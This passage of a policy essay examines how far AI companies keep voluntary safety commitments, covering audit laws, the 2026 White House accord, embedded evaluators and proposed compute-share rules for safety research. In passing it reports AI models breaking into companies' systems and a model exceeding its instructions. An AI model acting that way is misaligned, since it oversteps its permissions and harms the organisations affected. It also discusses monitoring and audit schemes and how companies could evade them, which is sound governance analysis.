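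*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the companies on 30 yes-or-no questions based on their promises. One promise included "empowering trust and safety teams", the staff who deal with harmful uses of a product. A company got the point if it named such a team and documented that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-question pairs, using only what the companies had made public by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76 percent of the scores, and the whole group settled the rest.

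The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The second-lowest average, 34 percent, was for rewarding people who report flaws. Companies averaged 92 percent on marking AI-generated content, but half of them made no audio or visual models and mostly got these points without doing anything.

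The individual questions are more informative than the totals:

| What the company had to show | Companies credited, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| It reports what its models can do | 16 |
| It belongs to a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| It reports which uses of its models are inappropriate | 15 |
| It shares information with other companies | 9 |
| Its forum shares information about risks | 7 |
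| It shares non-public information with the government | 2 |
| Its tests cover every risk named in the promises | 2 |
| It empowers its trust and safety team | 2 |
| It has a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |

All 16 companies described what their models can do, which also helps market them. All 16 belonged to a forum because they had joined a government consortium, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements that gave the government access to their models. Only Google and Inflection got the point for empowering their trust and safety teams, so OpenAI missed it despite scoring highest overall.

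These scores measure published evidence, so a company's actual conduct could be better or worse than its score. Only one of the eight promises required companies to publish anything, yet a company with excellent but secret security scores zero on security, even if it has a good reason for the secrecy. The scoring could also be too generous, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for a constructive step even if the company's other behaviour contradicted it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

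The study also does not compare the companies' conduct before and after they signed. The first seven signatories scored 69 percent on average, and the eight that joined that September scored 45 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early group's business practices already fit the promises better. If so, signing may have changed little. They recommend that future commitments state what evidence would count as fulfilment and require companies to report on it, for example after six months.

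### What responsible-AI teams can do about a launch date

Published documents seldom show whether a safety team can change a product. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed technology workers whose job was to bring ethics into product development. The researchers found that policies, practices and outcomes were decoupled, and described three obstacles.

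The companies were organized around product launches, so a concern that might delay a launch conflicted with everyone else's goal. They also rewarded progress on metrics, and prevented harm is hard to measure. Finally, they often reorganized their teams, which could separate ethics staff with little formal authority from the colleagues they depended on, who trusted them and knew how a product worked. These conditions made raising a problem a personal risk, particularly for workers from marginalized backgrounds.

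The third obstacle may also explain why ethics specialists did not gain influence the way Tilcsik's budget specialists did. The budget specialists stayed in one agency long enough to take over from the officials who had ignored the rules.

The interviews are now several years old, and the work has become more professional since. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. In the early studies, a developer might discover by accident that a model was biased and test it because she cared. Studies since 2023 describe specialized jobs, regular tests for bias, internal audits and steering committees. Some leading companies require a product to meet risk thresholds before release. Some employees' performance targets now include good documentation.

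More than 120 of the 161 studies, both recent and old, report that companies give responsible-AI work lower priority than other AI development. Product teams usually set the timetable and the budget. The responsible-AI staff have to fit their tests into whatever remains, so they check a model for obvious bias and skip the deeper analysis they would have done with more time. Company leaders often resist when this work would cost money or delay a launch. Many staff fear that their work is becoming a "check-the-box" exercise.

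Metrics can give responsible-AI work credibility, but they can also make it less substantive. In one study that Deng and colleagues cite, practitioners applied every fairness measure in a software toolkit without understanding them, then used the ones they had picked to justify the model. A manager who saw only the results would think the test had gone well.

A team's power to stop a product seems to depend on when it is consulted. Wang and colleagues gave Google and Inflection points partly because both had built trust and safety assessments into the steps before a launch. That timing at least lets a team present its findings before the decision. Even then, a risk threshold stops a product only if executives respect it when the deadline is close, and the review does not cover how often they do.

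Most of the evidence comes from asking people. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, only three observed practitioners at work, and only two ran controlled experiments. Staff on a small team have some interest in saying that it is too small. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, so their employer is part of the industry they are studying. Much of the research concerns fairness, explanations of a model's output, and documentation. Teams that deal with cyberattacks or loss of control over a model may have more influence, because such an incident would hurt the company itself.

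According to the review, regulation is one of the strongest arguments staff can use with their leaders. Regulation gives the company a reason to invest that does not depend on anyone's ethical commitment. But in finance, hiring and health care, which already had laws on privacy or discrimination, some companies formally required fairness tests without assigning people who knew how to run them.

### Why a company might stop at the visible minimum

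In *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) model mathematically how this can happen without anyone being confused or divided. An AI vendor selling a system to another business decides how open to make the system to checks and, separately, how much to spend on reducing harm. The customer buys only if the vendor meets a visible minimum, such as a set of documents or a standard test. After buying, the customer can monitor the system, but it has little to gain from finding problems if switching vendors is expensive. The regulator can punish harm only when there is usable evidence of it.

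In these conditions the vendor meets the visible minimum exactly. It has to do that much to win the customer. Anything more costs money and also makes penalties more likely, because openness produces evidence. The vendor reduces harm only as far as the expected penalties make it worthwhile. Burnat and Davidson call the result "proxy compliance" if the vendor reduces harm by less than would be best for society. When no independent auditor exists and the customer cannot realistically leave, this happens if

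$$\frac{P}{k}\left(1-\exp(-\alpha\,\bar t)\right) < M$$

Here $P$ is the size of the penalty, and $k$ measures how fast the cost of reducing harm rises. The visible minimum is $\bar t$, and $\alpha$ measures how much it helps to uncover evidence, so the bracket is the chance that the required documents alone reveal a problem. The left side is the reduction in harm that the vendor chooses, and $M$ is the reduction that would be best for society. Proxy compliance therefore occurs if penalties are small, evidence is scarce or reducing harm is expensive, even when documents aren't free and reducing harm wouldn't be ruinous.

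In their worked example, the chance of harm is 60 percent if the vendor does nothing, and the best outcome for society is to eliminate it. The documents have about an 18 percent chance of revealing a problem. With high switching costs and no audits, the chance of harm falls only to 37 percent. Easier switching lowers it to 27 percent, and adding strong independent audits lowers it to zero. If the customer could not leave at all, the inequality implies that penalties alone would need to be about 3.3 times as high to get the same result. The inputs are invented, so the example illustrates the mechanism but does not predict the effect of any law.

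The model explains why documents and harm can coexist, but it does not easily explain why companies differ so much. OpenAI and Anthropic published far more about their White House promises than Apple did, although no rule required it. Burnat and Davidson leave out competition between vendors and the reputations they build over time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, considers a similar motive very powerful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down about the practice, and says those companies then become much more interested in it. He calls this a "Race to the Top".

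He is describing his own company, but the motive is plausible. However, competing for recruits mainly rewards practices that job applicants can see. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that candidates may praise a practice to seem a good fit for Anthropic, which could mislead competitors about how much the practice matters to recruits. This competition could raise the minimum standard for visible practices across the industry and still leave a gap between those practices and the actual work.

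Independent audits are the strongest single remedy in the model, but Burnat and Davidson warn that they too can become ceremonial. An auditor and the company it audits may both benefit from looking rigorous. An audit's value depends on whether the auditor has independent access, may publish its findings, and works in a system where somebody acts on them.

### An audit law that let employers decide whether it applied

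Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required yearly independent audits of certain software that employers use to make hiring or promotion decisions. The audits must check for race and sex bias, and employers must publish the results and post a notice for job applicants.

For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) checked the websites of 391 employers with the help of 155 student investigators, and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The other employers may not have broken the law, because employers have considerable discretion to decide whether their software is covered. An employer whose software merely assists a human recruiter, for example, may conclude that it has nothing to audit. Wright and colleagues used the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders cannot tell whether an employer is breaking the law or is not covered by it.

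The same discretion makes the published audits hard to interpret. Nearly all of them reported that the software selected members of each group at least 80 percent as often as members of the most favoured group, a common rule of thumb in discrimination cases. The software may have been fair, or employers with worse results may have decided that the law did not apply to them and left their audits unpublished.

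In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city department responsible for enforcement had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. The department also relied largely on complaints, but rejected applicants usually have no way of knowing that software was involved.

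In terms of Burnat and Davidson's model, the law required evidence but let employers withhold it, and the expected penalty was close to zero. The model would predict the low number of reports. But this result comes from one weak law and is little evidence about a duty with a clear scope and an active inspector. Even full compliance would not have shown that the audits made hiring fairer. Courts had already come to treat employers' antidiscrimination policies as signs of fair treatment, and audit reports could come to be treated the same way.

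State laws on the most advanced AI models are clearer about whom they cover. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. A developer that ignores its framework is therefore breaking the law. But each company writes its own framework, so it can reduce its legal risk by promising less. Members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme similarly chose their own targets.

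### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic had voluntarily made a stronger promise. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, it committed to pause development of more capable models if its safety measures had not kept up. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect in February 2026, removed that promise. Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy relies instead on published safety plans and risk reports.

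Anthropic reasoned that a pause by one developer would not make the world safer if others carried on. The least careful companies would then set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. This is a serious argument that applies to any voluntary limit on a race, and it was just as true in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise.

Withdrawing a promise is different from decoupling. OpenAI kept affirming its compute pledge after disbanding the team at the centre of that pledge, whereas Anthropic changed its written policy, so outsiders could see what it no longer intended to do. Anthropic's change was more honest, but it also shows how little a voluntary commitment can guarantee, because a company can close the gap between policy and practice by weakening the policy. It is most likely to do so when keeping the promise is about to become burdensome.

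### Committees and auditors under the White House accord

On 29 September 2026, after a summer in which AI models had broken into several companies' systems, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The text fits on one page. Each company promises four layers of control, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026):

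- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they hack into other systems;
- an internal team, which the company will "empower", to make sure the controls work and problems get fixed;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess the same controls;
- an independent committee of the board to receive reports from the teams and auditors and see that the company deals with what they find.

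The structure is sensible. It resembles what the law required of large American banks after 2010, and it lets auditors reach the board without going through the product's managers. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called it "a significant positive step". According to the accord, it may make sense to turn the steps into law later.

Nobody can currently enforce the White House's AI accord. In *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring notes that the president himself described the approach as "self-policing." The companies have no common auditor or agreed method of testing, although they will meet to set standards, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Each company can therefore choose who audits it and, to a large extent, what the audit covers.

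The 2023 promises also used the word "empower", and by the end of 2024 only two of 16 companies had published enough to show that they had done it. The new text is no more specific about the team's powers. It does not specify whether the team can stop a training run or delay a release, or who decides its members' pay. Safety staff at Boeing had a formal duty to act independently, but their company supervisors still influenced their careers. Banks legally required to create a risk committee did not become measurably safer than those that already had one.

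An accord signed in September was unlikely to produce results by December. It would be easier to judge in a year if the companies published the names of their auditors, what the auditors were allowed to examine, and at least one problem the board committee made managers fix.

### Evaluators who work inside the company

In an essay published on 12 September, two weeks before the accord, Amodei proposed a more intrusive arrangement, in which AI companies would take in outside evaluators with "employee-like access". He committed Anthropic to doing this whether or not others did, and by November the company had begun working with such evaluators.

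METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to a critical blogger in techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker*. METR reported on 5 November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed around 80 percent of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI. It also said the evidence it gathered from staff was very hard to interpret.

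METR learned more than an ISO 14001 environmental auditor would because it looked at what was happening to the models as well as whether the company had procedures. The result is awkward for Anthropic because it supports people who think AI development is going too fast, though it also supports Amodei's own case for a slower pace. But the blogger writes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Some of it may have been commercially sensitive. Readers have to trust METR's conclusion without seeing much of the evidence for it, and METR had to rely on Anthropic for access.

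Amodei had compared evaluators such as METR to bank supervisors. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political scientist Dave Karpf (2026) rejects the comparison. He argues that bank supervisors have an effect because the government can impose serious penalties, which METR cannot do. He thinks the AI industry cannot be relied on to restrain itself, even if Amodei's worries are sincere. The industrial plants that Short and Toffel studied fit his point, because they kept their promises best when watched by a regulator that could punish them.

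An evaluator without power can still be useful if someone else acts on its findings, such as a board, a customer or a legislature. Amodei's November essay is partly in line with Karpf's position. It proposes a law that would have government agencies or licensed testers examine advanced models, require embedded evaluators, and let regulators block a model whose risks they judged unacceptable. In the blogger's account of the essay, Amodei writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

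His company's lobbying had been more cautious. In October, Politico reported on a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. As the blogger describes it, only the Commerce Department could have gone to court to stop a model, and only if the model posed an immediate danger of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The bill would also have overridden state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, which critics said included parts of SB 53. Anthropic said within days that it would revise the language on state law, and Amodei now wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed.

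### A six-week delay and a hundred reassigned staff

The same essay, published on 30 November, announced measures that would take effect without a law. Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Amodei said no particular incident had led to the decision.

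Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from the teams that train and run its models. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. It had also fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models.

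If these reports are accurate, the measures they describe are hard to dismiss as pure ceremony. The organizations Meyer and Rowan described adopted new structures so that their main work could go on undisturbed, whereas this company delayed its main work and took people away from it. Amodei says that leading American developers are often only a few months apart. If the gap were three months, a six-week delay would be almost half of it.

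The techtrenches.dev blogger doubts that the delay means much. Outsiders never saw the original schedule and won't see when training starts, and Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. It also kept releasing products, including two new models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The delay was already public, since Anthropic had disclosed in October, in the prospectus for its share sale, that it was postponing the training of a new model by more than a month.

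The prospectus is better evidence than the essay that Anthropic really moved the date because, as the blogger concedes, a false statement in a prospectus can have legal consequences. Investors could have read about the delay there weeks before Anthropic's share price rose 7 percent on 30 November, so the delay itself is unlikely to have caused the rise. Index funds also had to buy the shares that day. The rise therefore does not show whether investors regard such a delay as a cost.

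Anthropic is probably losing less than six weeks of work. It can use its chips for other work while the new model is on hold, and better security against theft protects its commercial secrets as well as the public. The company is also improving its training data and training environments to improve alignment, which could make its models more useful to customers. As with OpenAI's compute, the company itself decides what counts as safety work.

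Another measure depends even more on how research is classified. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research that makes future models more capable, but may use it for safety research. The blogger points out that the company itself decides which research falls into each category, and that the essay mentions no log or outside check. An embedded evaluator with access to records of who used the model, and for what, could check compliance without much difficulty.

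Other critics accept that the measures are real but think they fall short. The blogger thezvi grants that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts its own interests, though at other times it does not. His main objection is that even the industry's best practices are "woefully inadequate" for the systems it is trying to build. Evidence that Anthropic kept its commitments would not answer this objection, because it concerns whether the measures are sufficient.

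In September, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns raised by its own researchers, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The responsible-AI staff in Deng and colleagues' review rarely described having that kind of influence over a launch. But OpenAI's researchers raised their concerns two months after the company disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, when releasing another model that exceeded its instructions would also have been risky for the business. It is hard to know whether OpenAI would have halted the rollout without that recent incident.

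## Proposals to require a minimum share of compute for safety research

Anthropic and OpenAI chose to move people and chips to safety work in 2026, and they could choose to move them back. A required minimum share of compute for safety research would remove part of that choice, because it would bind every large developer regardless of what its competitors did. This is still only a proposal, and the people who developed it are unsure how to write the rule, mainly because it is hard to decide which work counts as safety research.

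### No American law sets a share

No law in the United States appears to require a minimum share of compute for safety research. California and New York make large developers publish safety frameworks, but *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) says American law requires almost no disclosure of how companies divide their compute. Requiring a minimum share for safety research would go much further than requiring disclosure.

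In late 2026, senators were negotiating a bill that would let the commerce secretary ask AI developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and send government auditors to test their products, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Anthropic's draft bill, also under discussion then, would require risk tests, published safety plans, incident reports and regular reviews by registered outside evaluators, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Neither bill is reported to require a minimum share of compute for safety research. Gan (2026) points out in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that the White House accord does not set one either.

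Companies could agree on a minimum share among themselves, but that might be illegal. Antitrust law can treat an agreement between rivals to slow their research as a restriction of output, and existing exemptions give only partial protection, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. An industry-wide minimum would therefore probably need government involvement.

### From a third of budgets to a quarter of compute

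OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20 percent covered only its own compute. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) called on all major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. They estimated that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications were about safety, and argued that companies could not solve the open problems just by training bigger models. They described a third as comparable to spending on capabilities and gave no further reason for the figure.

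The long list of eligible work includes understanding how models work inside, testing them for dangerous abilities, reducing bias, and building defences against AI-enabled attacks. It also includes making models behave reliably in new situations, which companies want anyway because unreliable products are hard to sell. Many companies could probably have counted existing work towards a good part of the proposed third of the budget. A budget share also doesn't ensure much compute for safety research, since a company could meet it by spending mainly on salaries.

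The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, made a more specific proposal in August 2026. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had just signed an open letter asking the US government to help develop ways to "pace" AI, meaning to deliberately slow the arrival of more capable systems. The group's *How to pace the US frontier* sets out several options, including a temporary pause and a limit on the risk a company may run each month. Another option would require companies to use, for example, at least 70 percent of their compute to serve customers and at least 25 percent for safety research that they publish. That would leave at most 5 percent for everything else, including capability research.

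This would be a drastic change. Anthropic estimated that about 6 percent of its research compute went to safety in one week of 2026, though Gan notes that the estimate relied on "best-effort" labels. If research took two-thirds of the company's compute, safety research would have received about 4 percent of the total. The AI Futures Project would therefore start with a floor of around 5 percent, low enough that little would go wrong if companies used all of it for capability research. The government would raise the floor towards 25 percent once the rule seemed to be producing safety research.

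The group would prefer risk estimates by outside assessors to fixed shares, because a company could then go faster when that was safe and would have a reason to adopt safer methods. Fixed shares also gain most of their extra time early, when AI is less capable and, in the group's view, the time is less valuable. But they are easier to check than a judgement about risk, and because they apply to every company equally, a government would find it harder to use them against a company it disliked. A limit on near-term risk might also do little for long-term safety research, whereas a minimum share would directly provide compute for it.

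### Publication instead of a test for safety

An ordinary minimum share requires someone to decide which projects count as safety research. The AI Futures Project thinks a regulator would find this very difficult. The company knows far more about its projects than the regulator does, and most research probably improves both safety and capability. Research on getting a model to follow instructions, for example, can prevent accidents and also make the model more useful to customers.

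The group's solution is to count only research that the company publishes, including code and results. A company that used this compute for capability research would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with all its competitors, so it would do better to use its unrestricted compute for that work and keep the results private. An auditor would then mainly have to check that the company had published what it ran, which is much easier than judging what the research was for. Companies could also meet the requirement by donating compute to outside safety organizations.

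Publication does not prevent companies from doing capability research under the safety heading. It removes the private advantage, but it also lets every developer use any useful method that is published. In its projections, the AI Futures Project assumes that a 25 percent safety share would advance capabilities as much as giving another 5 percent of compute to capability research. The 70 and 25 percent minimums leave at most 5 percent for capability research, so this would double the effective amount.

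A requirement to publish everything could also make the safety research less useful. The most informative experiments may involve a company's newest model and the code that trained it, which the company does not want to reveal. It might comply by studying an older or simplified model instead, but the results might not apply to the model it is about to release.

The AI Futures Project would allow some exceptions for this reason. Companies could withhold code that revealed a model's design if the auditors approved beforehand, and researchers could ask for more redactions case by case. The auditors would see the full records and make sure companies still published any progress in capabilities. But every exception requires the auditors to judge what a piece of research is worth to the company, and publication was supposed to make a similar judgement unnecessary.

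The group thinks another arrangement would be nearly as good. The research would stay inside the company, and auditors would verify that it was about safety and estimate how much the company would gain by using it to improve its best models. The government would adjust the minimum share according to those estimates. This would permit more relevant experiments, but it depends entirely on auditors who understand the research.

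### Logging, classification, disclosure and audit

In November 2026, members of the AI Futures Project addressed how outsiders could know what a company's chips are doing. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argued that almost every plan for slowing AI depends on outsiders knowing this, because a company can evade most restrictions by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. Under verified compute allocation disclosure, an outside auditor checking a company's report must establish that the visible chips are doing what the company claims and that there are no hidden ones.

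Lifland also explained why a limit should cover research as well as the training of new models. If a company only postponed training, its researchers could keep finding better methods. When training resumed, the company could use all of those methods at once, and its models' capabilities might jump.

A week later, Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, described the procedure in four steps.

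1. **Logging.** The company records every job that runs on its chips, including who started it, what type of chip it used and for how many hours. For research jobs the log also points to the code and data. When someone uses a trained model, the log records which model it was and whether the output will go into training.
2. **Classification.** The company converts its different chips into a common unit, then sorts the jobs with a mixture of AI and human judgement. A job counts as capability research if it makes models more capable at all, even if it also makes them safer.
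3. **Disclosure.** The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an account of its methods and likely errors. It also describes about 30 projects outside capability research, which it picks at random with a greater chance for projects that used more compute.
4. **Audit.** A third party verifies the disclosure.

The log would be new for at least one leading company. Anthropic assesses its compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", according to its share prospectus, as quoted by Gan.

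Dean and Larsen give an invented disclosure as an example. In it, capability research takes 64 percent of the company's compute. Customers get 21 percent, including 2 points whose output feeds back into training. Research without significant effects on capability gets 4 percent, and "safeguard classifiers", which check for misuse, get another 4 percent. The remaining 7 percent is idle, made up of spare chips, chips that are down, and new ones not yet in use.

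Dean and Larsen want to move compute away from capability research, so their plan needs a cap on that research instead of a minimum for safety research. In their second example, capability work's share of compute falls from 66 to 20 percent, counting the customer compute that feeds into training. Customers then get 51 percent, and safeguard classifiers and non-capability research get 11 percent each. In the version of the plan on their group's blog, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimated that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" (a rapid rise in capability driven by AI doing AI research) by a year. They thought a year would most likely not be enough to prevent AI from taking over, and wrote that they were not very confident in any given detail.

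The August plan's minimum shares for customers and safety research add up to 95 percent, but 7 percent of the sample company's chips are idle. The company could comply only if the rule excluded idle chips from the total, which would give it a reason to call chips idle when they were in use.

These proposals have known weaknesses. A company might use compute that the auditors do not see, including compute owned by someone else. It might classify capability research as something else, perhaps without anyone lying, because people tend to resolve doubtful cases in their employer's favour. Executives might deceive the auditors, or employees might deceive the executives. Dean and Larsen recommend publishing the figures where false statements have legal consequences, such as in financial reports, so that a chief executive has a personal reason to check them.

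They concede that the basic procedure would not withstand strong pressure to cheat, but think that extra measures could keep the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percentage points of the company's total compute, the error is tolerable for a cap on capability work, because a company that reported 20 percent might be doing 26, still far below the original 66. The same error would be serious for a low floor on safety research, because a company that reported 10 percent might be doing only the 4 percent it did before.

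Even an accurate count of chips would not measure how much more efficiently companies learn to use them. A METR employee quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* said that much of the acceleration in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently. A cap of 20 percent could therefore allow faster progress each year.

### How a floor and a cap reward relabelling

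Both rules give companies a reason to call capability research something else, but a company gains by overstating its safety research under a floor and by understating its capability research under a cap.

| What the company does | Helps it meet a safety floor | Helps it stay under a capability cap |
|---|---|---|
| Reports capability research as safety research | Yes | Yes |
| Reports capability research as customer service | No | Yes |
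| Counts misuse monitoring as safety research | Yes | No |
| Runs trivial safety studies on idle chips | Yes | No |
| Leaves chips used for capability research out of its report | Yes, because the total shrinks | Yes |

The definition used determines whether a company gets the benefit of the doubt on projects that mix safety and capability research. Under Dean and Larsen's definition, a job that improves capability at all is capability research, so the company would have to show that a mixed project had no significant effect on capability. If a floor counted any project with a safety purpose, the company could include the same project by pointing to that purpose. A floor could also use a strict definition, which would remove much of this difference.

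But a strict definition can discourage valuable safety work under either rule. Suppose a company has used up its allowance for capability research and its engineers propose a new training method that makes models more honest and more useful. The method would compete with ordinary training for the same limited compute, and under a floor it would not count toward the minimum. The company might prefer safety projects that are certain not to make its models more useful, even if the new method would prevent more harm.

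A cap also does not require any safety research. A company could move all the compute it takes from capability research to serving customers, and in Dean and Larsen's example, most of it goes there. The rule would then give safety research elsewhere more time but provide no compute for it. Only a floor requires a company to use chips for safety research, so a floor also gives it a reason to do worthless safety research that counts toward the minimum.

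### A 25 percent floor met on paper

Suppose a law requires the company in Dean and Larsen's sample disclosure to devote 25 percent of its compute to safety research, with no requirement to publish and no audit. The company starts at 4 percent, the share spent on research that has no significant effect on capability, so it is 21 percentage points short.

The lab can reach the required minimum without changing its main work. It counts the 4 points of compute used for safeguard classifiers, although these are a running cost and not research. It fills the 7 points of idle chips with trivial studies, such as running a standard safety test on an old model thousands of times with slightly different wording. In practice it could not use all of these chips, since some are spares or out of order. It also relabels 10 points of mixed work from its capability research as safety research. Some of that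 work does make models safer, so a manager could defend the new label without feeling dishonest.

The last column of the table shows what would still count if the company had to publish the research and an auditor applied Dean and Larsen's definitions.

| Use of compute | Share that counted as safety research at first | Share counted to meet the floor | Share that survives publication and audit |
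|---|---|---|---|
| Original safety research | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Safeguard classifiers | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Trivial studies on idle chips | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Relabelled mixed work | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| **Total, percent of all compute** | **4** | **25** | **11** |

The classifiers don't count because the auditor lists them separately. The company would not want to publish them anyway, since the details could help people evade them. The mixed work doesn't count because it improves capability. Having to publish it would also have discouraged the company from including the most valuable parts, since competitors could copy them.

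The trivial studies pass both checks because neither check measures whether anyone learned anything from them. The company loses nothing by publishing them, since no competitor wants them. The auditor correctly finds that the studies ran on the chips the company listed, used the hours it reported and did not make any model more capable.

The company is now 14 points short. If it makes up the difference by moving compute from capability research to more trivial studies, it ends up with 50 percent capability research, 21 percent trivial studies and the original 4 percent safety research. The floor has then slowed the company down, but a cap could have done the same and left the 14 points for customers.

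Publication would at least make the problem visible. If the company had to describe 30 projects chosen in proportion to their compute, about 25 of them would be trivial, and outside researchers would probably notice. That might embarrass the company and make it harder to hire safety researchers. But the law as described would not address the trivial work. Someone would have to judge the quality of research to reject it, and a regulator who did this strictly could also reject unusual projects that later turned out to matter.

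A company that runs such studies for show has decoupled policy from practice. But the studies might also come from sincere researchers with poor ideas, or from a team that suddenly has six times as much compute as it knows how to use, and the published record could look much the same in all three cases. This is a serious problem for a high minimum share, and one more reason to start low, because safety teams may need time to develop projects that can use so many chips.

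### What a floor could achieve if companies used it well

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, modeled what extra safety compute could achieve and where it should come from. The model has a single developer that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers, which get 50, 5 and 45 percent in the baseline. It covers the period in which AI goes from fully automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at nearly everything. With the baseline shares, this takes 18 months.

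For a given level of capability, Gan assumes that

$$\text{speed of capability research} \propto \sqrt{xK}$$

$$\text{speed of safety learning} \propto \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{s}{0.05}}$$

Here $x$ is the share of compute for capability research, $s$ is the share for safety research, and $K$ is the company's total compute, which doubles every six months. Halving the share for capability research slows it by about 29 percent. In the invented example, the cut from 64 to 50 percent would slow it by about 12 percent. Half of the baseline safety learning needs no dedicated compute, because a company learns something from the models it already uses. Doubling the safety share from 5 to 10 percent speeds up safety learning by only about a fifth.

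Gan looks for the division of compute least likely to lead to a catastrophe in which people permanently lose control of AI. Everything the company learns about safety reduces the risk from then on. The rule must not cause customers to lose more than 11.5 percent of the value of their services over the 18 months, or delay any level of capability by more than a year.

Gan assumes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe if nothing changes, a figure taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. In Gan's calculations, giving safety research a constant share of about 15 percent of compute, all of it diverted from customers, lowers the chance to 58 percent. Concentrating the research early in the period lowers it to 51 percent at the same cost. If the original chance is 25 percent, the early schedule lowers it to 14 percent. Gan does not present the 75 percent as an estimate, so the comparison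 between schedules is more useful than the levels of risk.

Gan's early schedule is roughly the opposite of the AI Futures Project's plan to start with a 5 percent floor and raise it to 25 percent. In Gan's best rule of this kind, safety research starts with more than a third of all compute and falls back to 5 percent by the midpoint of capability development. Early safety research reduces all the later risk, and customers lose less from it while models are weaker and compute is scarcer. But Gan assumes that the government can enforce the shares from the first day, whereas the AI Futures Project would start low to learn how to enforce them. Trying out a low floor before the dangerous period begins would be compatible with both approaches.

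### Who should give up the compute

Gan's main result is that the best place to take safety compute from depends on what happens to the research chips once capability research is finished. Taking compute from customers reduces their service immediately. Taking it from capability research gives safety research more time before each new level of capability, but it delays both better models and the day when the research chips become free for other uses. If customers could use those chips as soon as they became free, they would lose a lot from the delay, and it is better to take the safety compute from customers now. If customers could not use them, capability research should give up some compute too.

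The answer also depends on capability research's initial share of compute. If that share is above 64 percent, cutting it is the better choice in the model, whatever customers could use later. According to Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026, at least 73 percent of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. That figure includes free users and the company's own use of its models, so capability research's share could be below 64 percent. Gan nevertheless reads these accounts as favouring a cut in capability research. Larger cuts to customers' compute also strengthen the case for cutting capability research instead, because each further cut hurts customers more.

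A minimum share for safety research alone would let the company choose where that compute comes from. It could take the compute from customers and continue its capability research at full speed, or take it from capability research and leave customers' share intact. The AI Futures Project's separate minimum for customers would prevent the company from taking the compute from them.

### When safety research also makes models more capable

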